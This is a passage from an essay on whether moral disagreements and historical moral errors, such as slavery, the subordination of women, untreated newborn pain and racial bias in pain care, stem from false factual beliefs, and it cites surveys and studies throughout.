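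Participants also judged cases in which a man hit someone for different reasons. People in every society were more lenient if he was defending himself or needed to get past someone to put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, they were also much more lenient if he was insane or had made an honest mistake, such as thinking that a play fight was real. The Yasawans made no allowance for either. No society excused a man because he sincerely believed that hitting a weak person was praiseworthy.

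The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that such answers are comparable. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he questioned whether words like "bad" and "punishment" mean the same thing in every society, and suggested that the Yasawans may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale each time. Always pointing to the middle can't be the whole explanation, since the Yasawans distinguished self-defence from an unprovoked blow. But Barrett conceded in reply that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some or even all of the variation.

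Barrett and Saxe (2021) suggest one such difference in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* In one version of the poisoning story, the man puts insecticide in the water because he thinks it is safe. People who depend on scarce water may think nobody should risk putting *anything* in a shared supply. They would then blame him for carelessness even though he meant no harm. Someone in Los Angeles might agree if she knew how little water there was.

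Work in Madagascar shows how easily an outsider could mistake a difference in factual beliefs for one in basic values. Many people there believe that incest brings disaster on the whole community, such as failed crops and the deaths of children, even if the couple did not know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people seem to ignore intentions when they respond to incest, but understand that intentions matter to blame. The same people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Because they believe incest harms the whole community, they have a reason to repair the damage whoever is at fault, as a town would repair a burst dam.

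### Do philosophers agree?

Philosophers may be a better test than survey participants, because they spend years examining each other's arguments and probably know the relevant facts. Leiter thinks their disagreements are the clearest challenge to moral realism.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers who completed a survey in 2020. They disagreed about which general theory of ethics is right. *Consequentialists* judge acts by their results, *deontologists* think some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, and *virtue ethicists* start from what makes a good character. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest gave other answers, and some chose more than one.

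| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should one divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five people from the trolley? | No 56%, yes 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk 26%, neither 18% |
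| Is abortion permissible in the first three months? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |

Philosophers agreed much more about abortion and capital punishment than about ethical theories. People with different theories can reach the same verdict, so counting rival theories exaggerates how much philosophers disagree about what to do.

The footbridge case comes closest to a moral disagreement in which the facts are agreed, because respondents are told that pushing the man will save five people. Many of Liu and Ditto's participants still doubted that his body would stop the trolley. Philosophers have more practice at accepting such stipulations, yet more than a fifth of them would push him and over half would not.

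Philosophers disagree about some of the facts that bear on the other questions. In the same survey, 65% thought some fish are conscious and 15% thought none are, a belief that could affect whether they think eating fish is wrong. About 19% believed in God and 67% were atheists, so some who disagree about abortion may hold different religious premises.

Even a disagreement that isn't radical can cast doubt on what people think they know. Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She has in mind hotly contested questions such as meat-eating and capital punishment. Her argument seems to apply better to meat-eating, where philosophers are almost evenly divided, than to capital punishment, where most are on one side.

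But a majority of philosophers could be wrong. In the survey, 53% favoured socialism and 30% capitalism, so their agreement about the death penalty may be partly due to shared politics. Philosophers' careers and reputations also depend on the positions they have defended. These reasons to doubt that philosophers are ideal judges weaken the evidence from their agreements as much as the evidence from their disagreements.

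Parfit's reply, that secular ethics is young, is harder to assess. If religious authorities discouraged people from questioning moral beliefs, as they once discouraged some scientific research, philosophers may have had too little time to reach agreement. But scientists who disagree can often run an experiment that one side expects to fail. It isn't clear what similar test could help a consequentialist and a deontologist who expect exactly the same results from pushing the man. Parfit gave a good reason not to treat present disagreement as permanent, but more time may not end it.

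### What a study would have to rule out

No study has yet shown that a moral disagreement is radical, because none has ruled out all the other explanations. To do that, researchers would have to check that the participants were judging the same act and using the rating scale in the same way. They would also have to measure every factual belief that might affect the verdicts, including forecasts and religious beliefs, and make sure that nobody had a personal stake in the answer. The participants would then need time to hear the best arguments on each side and remove contradictions from their views.

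The story of the framed man would be a good first test case. Researchers could ask Chinese and American participants how likely the truth is to come out, how many people a riot would kill, and how a false conviction would affect trust in the courts. They could then compare participants who gave the same answers, let them discuss the case over several weeks, and see how many still disagreed. A pair who did would be strong candidates for radical disagreement, though they might still differ in some belief that nobody had asked about.

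Philosophers also disagree about which influences on a judgment count as distortions. Many would count emotion as one, but others think emotions can help us notice what matters. Suppose one participant refuses to frame the innocent man because she vividly imagines him in his cell. If researchers treat her compassion as a bias, they will say she might change her mind under ideal conditions. If they think it helps her see how badly the authorities are treating him, they may instead say that the participants who feel nothing for him are reasoning badly.

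## Did false factual beliefs sustain slavery and the subordination of women?

Almost everyone now thinks that slavery was wrong and that women should have the same legal rights as men. If anybody has ever made a moral error, the people who defended slavery and the legal subordination of women did. Their books, speeches and medical reports were full of false factual claims. Those false beliefs may have caused the error, and reform may have come when people learned better. But the practices may instead have produced the beliefs, because people who profit from a practice have a reason to believe whatever excuses it.

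### What slavery's defenders claimed

In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves, and that these "natural slaves" are better off under a master. He knew that critics thought slavery rested on force alone, and he agreed that it was unjust to enslave captives who were not slaves by nature. His claim about what slaves could do was a factual one, and he did not always write as if he believed it. He recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if they are better off enslaved.

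More than two thousand years later, defenders of slavery in the American South made similar claims in medical terms. In 1851 the Louisiana doctor Samuel Cartwright announced that he had discovered *drapetomania*, a disease that made slaves run away, and recommended whipping to prevent it. He said another disease made them work slowly and break things.

Slaveholders also insisted that slaves were content. James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the US Senate in 1858 that they were happy, without ambition, and too weak in intellect to cause trouble. The Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh thought they were better off than factory workers, because an owner had to feed them when they were old or ill.

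The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers this claim in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' 2018 interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*. She observes that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. (A few free Black people did petition for enslavement in the 1850s, usually because their state would otherwise have expelled them and split up their families.) Slaves who stayed also broke tools and walked off plantations without a pass, which Anderson counts as resistance. Cartwright saw the same conduct but called it a disease, so he treated the best evidence that slaves were unhappy as evidence that they were ill.

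Other claims were about what would happen after abolition. In 1832 Thomas Dew, a professor in Virginia, valued the state's slaves at about $100 million and its land and houses at $206 million, and warned that freeing and deporting the slaves would destroy a third of Virginia's wealth. If the freed people had stayed, Virginia would not have lost their ability to work, which would have belonged to them instead of to slaveholders. Dew thought that in that case they would refuse to work and turn to violence. That prediction was a factual claim, but his calculation also left out what the slaves themselves would gain, and an error about economics doesn't explain that omission.

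Emancipation in the British Caribbean soon tested such forecasts. Parliament's act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people, most of whom had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The freed people did not massacre the planters, but the planters were right to expect losses. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half over the following decade.

### Defences that could survive a correction

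By the counterfactual test, a slaveholder's belief that Black people were less intelligent than he was mattered only if learning otherwise would have changed his mind about slavery. Thomas Jefferson owned slaves until he died, even though he recognized that the belief could not justify slavery. In 1809 he wrote of Black people that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him the owner of other people.

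Several common defences of slavery did not mention inferiority. One was that a man had bought his slaves lawfully, so the state had no right to take them. This idea shaped abolition, as Parliament paid £20 million to British slave owners and nothing to the slaves. Fitzhugh appealed to rank, since he thought that most people of any colour needed a master and that slavery would suit many white workers too.

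Ministers such as Thornton Stringfellow, a Virginia Baptist, defended slavery by pointing out that in the Bible the patriarchs owned slaves, the law of Moses regulated slavery, and Jesus did not forbid it. Their opponents could agree with them about what the text contained. According to *The Problem of Moral Progress*, moderate antislavery Protestants could not use the literal text of the Bible to condemn slavery, so they argued that it had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin.

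A slaveholder might use all these arguments at once and drop whichever one a critic had just refuted, much as a supporter of the death penalty may switch from deterrence to retribution. It is therefore hard to tell from slaveholders' writings which of their beliefs, if any, their support for slavery depended on.

### The case against women's education and the vote

Doctors also supplied arguments for keeping women out of universities. In *Sex in Education* (1873), Edward Clarke of Boston, a former Harvard professor, held that the body has limited energy. He thought a girl who studied hard during menstruation would divert energy from her reproductive organs to her brain and might become infertile. He supported this with a handful of case histories.

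The New York doctor Mary Putnam Jacobi replied to Clarke with a survey of 268 women and measurements of pulse and strength over the menstrual cycle. She concluded that healthy women had no need to stop work. In 1885 an association of women graduates published a survey of 705 graduates, more than three quarters of whom reported good health. The survey would have missed women who had left college because of illness, but it was still much better evidence than Clarke's.

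Arguments against women's suffrage mixed factual claims with other kinds of claims. In 1912 the bacteriologist Almroth Wright told readers of *The Times* that women's physiology always threatened to upset their minds, a claim that evidence could refute. But an appeal against suffrage signed in 1889 by 104 women, led by the novelist Mary Ward, did not rely on the claim that women were less intelligent. It argued that men did the work of the army, the navy, heavy industry and shipping, and so should decide national policy on these matters. Other opponents said that a law is worthless unless voters can physically enforce it.

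These arguments contain true premises about what women did at the time. Someone could accept all of these premises and still think that women should have a say in whether their country goes to war, because the war will affect them too. The same person could also object that Parliament allowed elderly men to vote, even though they would not fight either.

### Mill on what nobody could know

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that no one knew what women were naturally like, because people had only observed women after men had raised them to be obedient and denied them an education and entry to most professions. He compared women to a tree kept half in a hothouse and half in the snow. A gardener who forgot what he had done might think the tree naturally grew on one side and withered on the other.

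Mill thought that men had particularly poor evidence about women. A man typically knew one woman well, his wife, and she had reasons not to tell him everything, because the law gave him power over her. Mill also mocked the argument that women must be less intelligent because their brains are smaller, pointing out that by the same reasoning a whale would be far cleverer than any man.

Not knowing what women can do does not show that they can do what men do. Mill therefore added the premise that anyone who wants to restrict another person's liberty has to justify the restriction. He also argued that forbidding women to do what they are naturally unable to do is pointless, since competition will keep them out. An opponent who cared less about liberty and more about preserving the family as it was could have accepted everything Mill wrote about the evidence and still kept the restrictions until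 women had proved themselves, which they could hardly do while the restrictions were in force.

Opponents of slavery had used a similar argument. The American doctor Benjamin Rush wrote in 1773 that slavery damages people's moral and intellectual faculties, so slaves' apparent failings are not evidence of their nature. Conceding this damage was risky, because a slaveholder could reply that people so badly damaged were not ready for freedom. Jorati (2024) finds that eighteenth-century opponents of transatlantic slavery also drew on natural law, Christian theology, moral feeling, economics and self-interest.

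### Mistake, excuse or indifference?

British abolitionists worked hard to correct people's factual beliefs. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell recount in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that abolitionists published the life stories of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and sent freed people on speaking tours, so that audiences could see how well they reasoned. Abolitionists then appealed to consistency, arguing that if Europeans have a right to freedom because they can reason, Africans have it too.

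Defenders of the slave trade also made false claims that had nothing to do with Africans. They praised the trade as a training ground for the navy, until the campaigner Thomas Clarkson went through ships' muster rolls and showed how many of the sailors died.

If such corrections brought about abolition, false beliefs had been sustaining slavery. But slaveholders may have adopted those beliefs because they needed an excuse for it. Grynaviski and Munger (2017), in *Reconstructing Racism*, argue that white Southerners devised racism to protect the legal ownership of slaves and to explain, to themselves and to outsiders, how a good person could own one. They point out that leaders of the founding generation had generally called slavery a necessary evil, and that Southerners defended it as a positive good only later. Experiments on self-serving judgment make this process plausible.

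Other people seem to have needed no excuse. The Virginian politician Patrick Henry wrote in 1773 that he kept slaves because it would be inconvenient to live without them, and that he could not justify it. The English clergyman John Newton had captained slave ships, so he knew more about conditions on board than almost any abolitionist. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he had no scruples about the trade at the time, although he was deeply religious, and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

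Anderson finds unequal concern even in the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery. Condorcet thought that both women and slaves were being denied their rights. He wanted women to have theirs immediately, but he proposed to free slaves over decades, partly because he feared that sudden abolition would ruin the owners and the economy. He may have had evidence that freeing slaves would cost more than giving women the vote, but it is hard to imagine him asking white women to remain someone else's property for decades.

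The philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks people put up with slavery because they could not seriously imagine doing without it, so moral argument against it had little effect until they could. He doubts that they failed to notice how bad it was. His explanation fits the classicist and philosopher Bernard Williams's view of the Greeks, which Philobiblon's *A moral test* summarises. According to Williams, most Greeks thought that their society depended on slavery, regarded enslavement as terrible luck, and hoped that it would not happen to them. Most did not try to show that slavery was just.

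On this account, a factual belief about how an economy works helped to sustain slavery. Seeing a prosperous country without slaves might have corrected that belief, but books proving that slaves were intelligent would not have. The explanation works less well for the American South in the 1850s, where planters could see farms and factories prospering on free labor in the North but still grew more attached to slavery.

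### What changed first?

Many British abolitionists opposed slavery while still holding false beliefs about Africans. If those beliefs had sustained slavery, we would expect people to have given them up first. In 1807, the year Britain abolished the slave trade, William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom (Acton Institute, *Heroes and Monsters*). According to Buchanan and Powell, British abolitionists devoted much of their effort to the suffering of slaves at sea and to rebutting forecasts of revenge and economic ruin.

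Buchanan and Powell also date the start of a "century of scientific racism" to about 1840, just after the British had freed their slaves. White Americans' belief in Black inferiority survived the end of slavery in 1865 and helped justify segregation. So people ended slavery without first correcting the belief that supposedly sustained it.

In the United States, the racial theories grew more elaborate as opposition to slavery grew. In 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia, and the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison founded his newspaper in Boston. The Virginia legislature then debated whether to act against slavery, and in 1832 the lower house voted 73 to 58 not to. Dew published his defence of slavery that year, and Cartwright published his account of slaves' supposed diseases two decades later. Both wrote after cotton had made slaves more valuable and critics had made owning them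 less respectable, and no discovery about Black people prompted their work.

This is good evidence that Southerners first produced these theories as excuses, but the theories could still have helped sustain slavery afterward. A white child born in South Carolina in 1835 would have learned them from teachers, doctors and clergymen, and might have believed them sincerely before he ever owned anybody. These false beliefs could then have led him to judge slavery acceptable, even if his grandfather had adopted them only after making that judgment.

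The timing of Britain's campaign against slavery depended on political and social conditions as well as argument. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Brown traces the campaign of the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Buchanan and Powell add that Britain had high literacy, many private printing presses, a government increasingly responsive to public opinion, and religious groups, above all the Quakers, that did not depend on the state for money. Other countries were about as rich, and people there had read the same philosophers, but their abolitionist movements achieved less.

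Self-interest also shaped views on slavery, even though Britain abolished its slave trade while the trade was still profitable. The New York Review of Books cites the historian Seymour Drescher's term for this, "econocide". More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade in the winter of 1787–88. Few of them can have owned a share in a plantation, so they had little to lose by opposing the trade beyond giving up sugar. Slaveholders had far more to lose, and they seldom changed their minds.

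University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman* attributes emancipation partly to political crises that split the proslavery side in Britain, and partly to resistance by slaves in the Caribbean, which convinced legislators that slavery could not last. A legislator could have voted for emancipation because he now expected another revolt, without changing his opinion of Black people or starting to care about them.

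80,000 Hours treats the rarity of lasting campaigns against slavery as evidence that abolition was not inevitable. Many civilisations practised slavery and some of their members questioned it, but only one successful movement against it arose, in eighteenth-century Britain. If slavery had depended on an obvious mistake, people in several places would probably have noticed the mistake independently. This inference is limited because, once Britain began to suppress slavery in other societies, nobody could observe what those societies would have done on their own.

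Closer contact with the victims did not reliably correct false beliefs about them. Slaveholders lived among slaves from birth, and slaves raised many of their children. Men had even closer contact with women. Mill's remark about wives helps explain why slaveholders and men learned so little, since people under someone's power have good reasons to hide what they think.

For women, practice often changed before expert opinion did. Women's share of American college students rose from about 21% in 1870 to 37% in 1900, while doctors were still arguing about Clarke's theory. The students' good health then became evidence against it. Anderson would call this an *experiment in living*, in which people try a new arrangement and see whether they can accept the results.

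Such evidence could take decades to change a law. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and most of Europe had done so by 1950. Swiss men could see that families and governments in neighbouring countries had survived the change, yet in 1959 two thirds of those who voted refused to let women vote in national elections. The measure did not pass until 1971, when two thirds supported it. Ignorance of the consequences cannot explain much of that delay.

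### Not wanting to know

People can also keep a false belief by deliberately not examining it. Michele Moody-Adams calls this *affected ignorance*, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. For example, a mother might never ask how her son can afford the expensive presents he gives her. Moody-Adams thinks that no culture makes its members unable to question slavery, because anyone who understands the sentence "there are slaves" can form its negation, and so can imagine a society without slaves.

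Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, replies that some people did look into the question and still got it wrong. Aristotle considered the objections to slavery, although as a privileged man he had every incentive to ignore them. Benson suggests that slavery hid the evidence, because it gave slaves no chance to use some of their abilities and so aristocrats rarely saw them. He finds it even less plausible to accuse a slave of affected ignorance, since a man brought up to think of himself as somebody's equipment could form the sentence "there are no slaves" without having any reason to take it seriously.

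Benson is convincing about the slave but less so about Aristotle. Greeks enslaved other Greeks in war, so a free man could become a slave without any change in his ability to reason. Aristotle knew this, and he knew that some of his contemporaries had correctly concluded that nobody is a slave by nature. That does not prove that he chose to be wrong. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* argues that culpable ignorance often results from a vice and usually does not begin with a conscious decision to do wrong. An arrogant man, for example, may never wonder whether the people he considers inferior are his equals.

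Affected ignorance, like Ben's forecast about the speed limit, can look like a simple factual mistake even when evidence would do little to correct it. The mother might refuse the presents if she knew her son sold drugs, but she will not read a newspaper report about him. Anderson concludes that criticism alone seldom moves powerful people, and that others have to disrupt their lives until they can no longer ignore the issue. Her examples are escapes, boycotts and petitions in the case of slavery, and strikes and blocked streets during the American civil rights movement.

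### Does cruelty depend on thinking the victim less than human?

If people enslave or kill others only when they believe them to be less than human, a false factual belief lies behind some of the worst acts in history. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith defends a similar view in *Less Than Human* (2011). He thinks most people are strongly reluctant to kill or brutalise other humans, and that they overcome this reluctance by coming to believe that certain people only look human and have the inner nature of an animal or a monster.

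The philosopher Kate Manne disagrees in *Down Girl* (2017), a book about misogyny. She argues that seeing someone as human includes seeing that they can be a rival, a traitor or an upstart, and that we wouldn't resent someone as an upstart if we didn't see them as human. A man who beats his wife for defying him knows that she has a will of her own, and he is trying to break it.

In 1852 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that slaveholders had already admitted that slaves were human. Southern states punished slaves for dozens of crimes and made it illegal to teach them to read, and he observed that nobody passes such laws about cattle. Fitzhugh openly admitted that slaves were human, and he objected to the theory that Black people were a separate species partly because it would encourage owners to treat them as beasts.

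Smith has since argued that dehumanisers see their victims as human and subhuman at once, and that this is why they find them so disturbing. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because evidence that a slaveholder recognised a slave's humanity no longer counts against it.

Experiments suggest that the effect of dehumanising beliefs depends on why someone does harm. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported in 2017 that dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for personal gain, but not more willing to harm them because they seemed to deserve it. To punish someone, one has to suppose that they can understand what they did and feel the punishment. Owners exploited slaves for gain, so dehumanisation could have made that easier, but they also relied on the slaves' human understanding whenever they punished them. However, the participants were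 answering questions in a study, without the financial interest in slavery or the social pressure against freeing slaves that owners faced.

Research on Nazi propaganda also gives a mixed picture. Alexander Landry, Ram Orr and Kayla Mere found in 2022 that, in the years before the Holocaust, propaganda about Jews used fewer and fewer words for human feelings. After the killing began, it used more words for planning and intention, which fit a view of Jews as dangerous enemies better than a view of them as insects.

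Buchanan and Powell see dehumanising propaganda as indirect evidence of moral progress. If most people thought it acceptable to kill any human outside their own group, nobody would need to persuade them that the victims were vermin. This seems right about propaganda aimed at a reluctant public. But they also describe a manual that told German teachers to teach the Golden Rule as applying only to "racial comrades". A child could learn from that lesson to disregard a Jewish neighbour's suffering without forming any false belief about how much he suffered. Similarly, hardly anyone claimed that women were not human, yet the law let a husband control his wife's property.

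### Looking for errors of our own

Slavery and the subordination of women suggest some signs that a present-day practice may rest on a similar error. The people who defend it profit from it and also produce most of the evidence about its victims, who cannot easily speak for themselves. Defenders explain away the victims' apparent distress, as Cartwright did, and forbid them to do things they supposedly cannot do.

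These signs are reasons to investigate, but they prove nothing by themselves. Adults deny small children the vote, say it is for the children's own good, and overrule their protests, yet adults are mostly right about what small children can do. We can partly check this because children grow up, and most do not later consider the rule unjust. Former slaves had also lived both under slavery and in freedom, and they overwhelmingly condemned slavery. A list of warning signs drawn only from cases in which defenders were wrong does not show how often the same signs appear when defenders are right.

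We cannot assume that science will prevent such errors. In the early twentieth century, many respected scientists believed that poverty, crime and drunkenness came from bad heredity, and governments in the United States, Canada and Scandinavia sterilised people against their will. The false genetics mattered because it made sterilisation seem like a public health measure. Buchanan and Powell suspect that it also appealed to the middle and upper classes because it let them blame social problems on the bodies of the poor rather than on the economic system. Their book chapter *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* cites research on motivated reasoning and on false beliefs that persist after correction as grounds for doubting that we are immune to the moral errors of earlier generations.

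Anderson's remedy works best for people who can organise. Slaves could escape, publish their stories and rebel, and women could petition Parliament and go to prison for the vote. Farm animals and people not yet born can do none of this. If we are wronging them, the correction will have to come from those who benefit, and hardly any slave owners changed their minds first.

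## How much moral error comes from misjudging what others feel and want?

Slaveholders had a financial reason to believe that their slaves were happy, but people with nothing to gain can also misjudge what others feel. A nurse with one dose of painkiller for two patients might give it to the one she thinks is in more pain. If the other patient is in more pain, she has treated the wrong one by her own standards.

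Nobody has estimated how much moral error comes from misjudging what others feel and want. Researchers have measured how badly people misjudge others in several areas of life, but they have less often tested whether correcting those misjudgments makes people act better.

### Surgery on newborns

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade about an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. The report found that 77% of the newborns received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants don't relieve pain, but they stop a baby from moving or crying, so the surgeon sees no sign of distress.

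The doctor Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues tested this practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies had the heart operation with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight of them, chosen at random, also received the strong painkiller fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger hormonal stress responses and more complications afterwards. A second trial, *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988), compared 36 newborns with and without the anaesthetic halothane, and the stress response was again larger without it.

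We can't tell from hormones what a baby feels, since a person's body can react to a wound while they are unconscious. But doctors could see a case for fentanyl without knowing what the babies felt, because those who got it recovered better.

*Neonatal Pain in Very Preterm Infants* says that doctors withheld anaesthesia from newborns on two assumptions, that newborns felt no pain and that the drugs were too risky. The first is often given as the reason, but *Fetal Pain* reports that many clinicians cited the risks of opiates, not evidence that babies were insensitive. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) surveyed a British and Irish association of specialists, and 60 of its 66 members replied. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, yet were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. Some may have changed their minds only recently, as the survey came out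 a year after Anand's first trial. Still, it suggests that mistaken beliefs about the drugs did at least as much harm as mistaken beliefs about pain. Anand's trial challenged both beliefs, so its influence doesn't show which had mattered more.

Doctors were also under public pressure. According to Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*, Anand's colleagues responded to his work with little enthusiasm until newspapers presented it as a scandal about disgraceful doctors. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, also credits Jill Lawson, who campaigned for change after her premature son Jeffrey had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

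By 1993, when *Neonatal pain* surveyed 352 specialists in newborn medicine, almost all of them thought that the most premature babies could feel pain, and most said they always advocated anaesthesia during surgery. But *A Cross-Sectional Survey of Pain and Pharmacological Analgesia*, which counted 2,134 smaller invasive procedures on 239 babies in Canadian intensive care units, found that staff gave a drug specifically for only 17 of the procedures (0.8%). In another 129 cases, the baby was already receiving painkillers for some other reason.

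Many of the people doing these procedures knew they were painful. The doctors and nurses in *Pain and pain management in newborn infants* (1997) believed that babies suffered significant pain from procedures and that this pain was still not treated well enough. Others may accept that newborns feel pain but overlook it in particular procedures. In *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, everyone surveyed in Nigerian newborn units agreed that newborns feel pain, but fewer than a fifth of the doctors recognised it in procedures such as drawing blood from a vein.

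Caution about drugs can also be justified. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* describes a planned trial of morphine for babies during painful procedures, which researchers later stopped early because the drug was interfering with the babies' breathing. But the paper also reports that babies in intensive care undergo about ten painful procedures a day and get specific relief less than a quarter of the time, even counting comforts such as being held against their mother's skin. Caution about drugs can't explain why staff so often omit comforts that don't involve drugs.

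### Race and pain

In 2016 the psychologist Kelly Hoffman and her colleagues asked 222 white American medical students and junior doctors to distinguish real biological differences between Black and white people from false ones. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, report that 40% of the first- and second-year students believed Black people have thicker skin.

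The trainees also rated the pain of an imaginary Black patient and an imaginary white one, and recommended treatment for each. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that about half of the trainees held false beliefs of this kind, and that they gave the Black patient lower pain ratings and less suitable treatment. The rest rated the Black patient's pain higher than the white patient's and showed no bias in treatment. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* is therefore misleading when it describes the study as showing that medical trainees in general believe Black people feel less pain.

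Hoffman's team measured the false beliefs but did not correct them, so we don't know whether correcting them would have changed anyone's treatment decisions. Trainees who were already prejudiced may have been more likely both to believe the claim about skin and to discount a Black patient's pain. Earlier work also suggests that beliefs about biology are only part of the problem. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. Two of their six experiments traced this to status, apparently because people suppose that hardship toughens those who live through it, which someone could think even with accurate beliefs about skin.

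Asking patients how much they hurt does not always solve the problem. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* cites a study of emergency patients with broken limbs, in which Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive painkillers despite reporting similar pain. The doctors may have disbelieved the Black patients and so misjudged their pain, or they may have judged it correctly and done less about it.

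### How bad is it to be disabled?

A doctor who expects a disabled patient to be miserable may advise against treatment that would keep the patient alive. Yet many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes a 1999 study in which Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% called their quality of life good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the *disability paradox*, because outsiders expect much lower ratings. The result is evidence against assuming that such lives are usually bad, but it doesn't show that disability makes no difference, since almost half of the group rated their quality of life lower.

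*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reviews possible explanations. When healthy people imagine a disability, they concentrate on what would change. Someone imagining blindness may think of the books and faces she could no longer see, and forget that she would still have her friends and enjoy her meals. People also underestimate how well they would adapt.

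Disabled people may also use the rating scale differently. A man of eighty may call his health "7 out of 10" because he compares himself with other men his age. The same article cites evidence that such rescaling happens but can't be the main explanation for the gap.

*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who have a feeding tube, argues that people asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience. Albrecht and Devlieger had supposed that people add up the good and the bad. If the study is right, a high rating is sincere but leaves out much of what an outsider wants to know.

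Not everyone adapts to disability, however. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies that followed people after they became disabled and found lasting declines in well-being for some of them. Surveys of people who have lived with a disability for years may therefore be a poor guide to the first months after an accident.

Some philosophers distrust these ratings even when people adapt completely. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who can't get something may stop wanting it, so a deprived person can be contented and still badly off. Mill had a similar worry about women raised to be obedient. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, replies that dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation to misfortune assumes that disability *is* a misfortune. People also adapt to parenthood,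 but hardly anyone discounts what parents say about their lives.

Barnes is right that adaptation alone doesn't make a report false. If a paralysed woman has come to enjoy her days and says so, she has told us accurately how she feels. Those who still think she has lost something important are relying on a view about what makes a life go well.

### Speaking for a patient

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. David Shalowitz and his colleagues reviewed how accurate such predictions are in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). They collected 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and their *surrogates*, the people who would decide for them, separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates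 and 19,526 pairs of answers, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

In a review of surrogate decision-making, surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the review found no significant difference in accuracy between surrogates chosen by patients and those assigned by law.

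Even that may exaggerate what surrogates know, because many patients want the same thing. Another study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about emergency treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Their surrogates predicted correctly in 192 cases, while a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been correct in 195.

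Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*, which compares actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said "yes", so if they had answered independently, they would have agreed in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1% of cases. They actually agreed in 96%. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the greatest possible improvement, which gives (96 − 95.1) ÷ (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. In a scenario about joining one kind of drug trial, kappa was −0.02, so the surrogates did no better than chance.

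The evidence is mixed on whether families who have talked about dying judge a patient's wishes more accurately. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with greater accuracy, while Shalowitz's review found no significant benefit overall. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, the talks could increase surrogates' confidence but not their accuracy.

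Wrong predictions don't always lead to wrong decisions, and some wrong decisions have other causes. Patients' answers about an imagined coma may differ from what they would want if they were really ill. Doctors may also fail to act on wishes a patient has stated plainly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

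### Misjudging the neighbours

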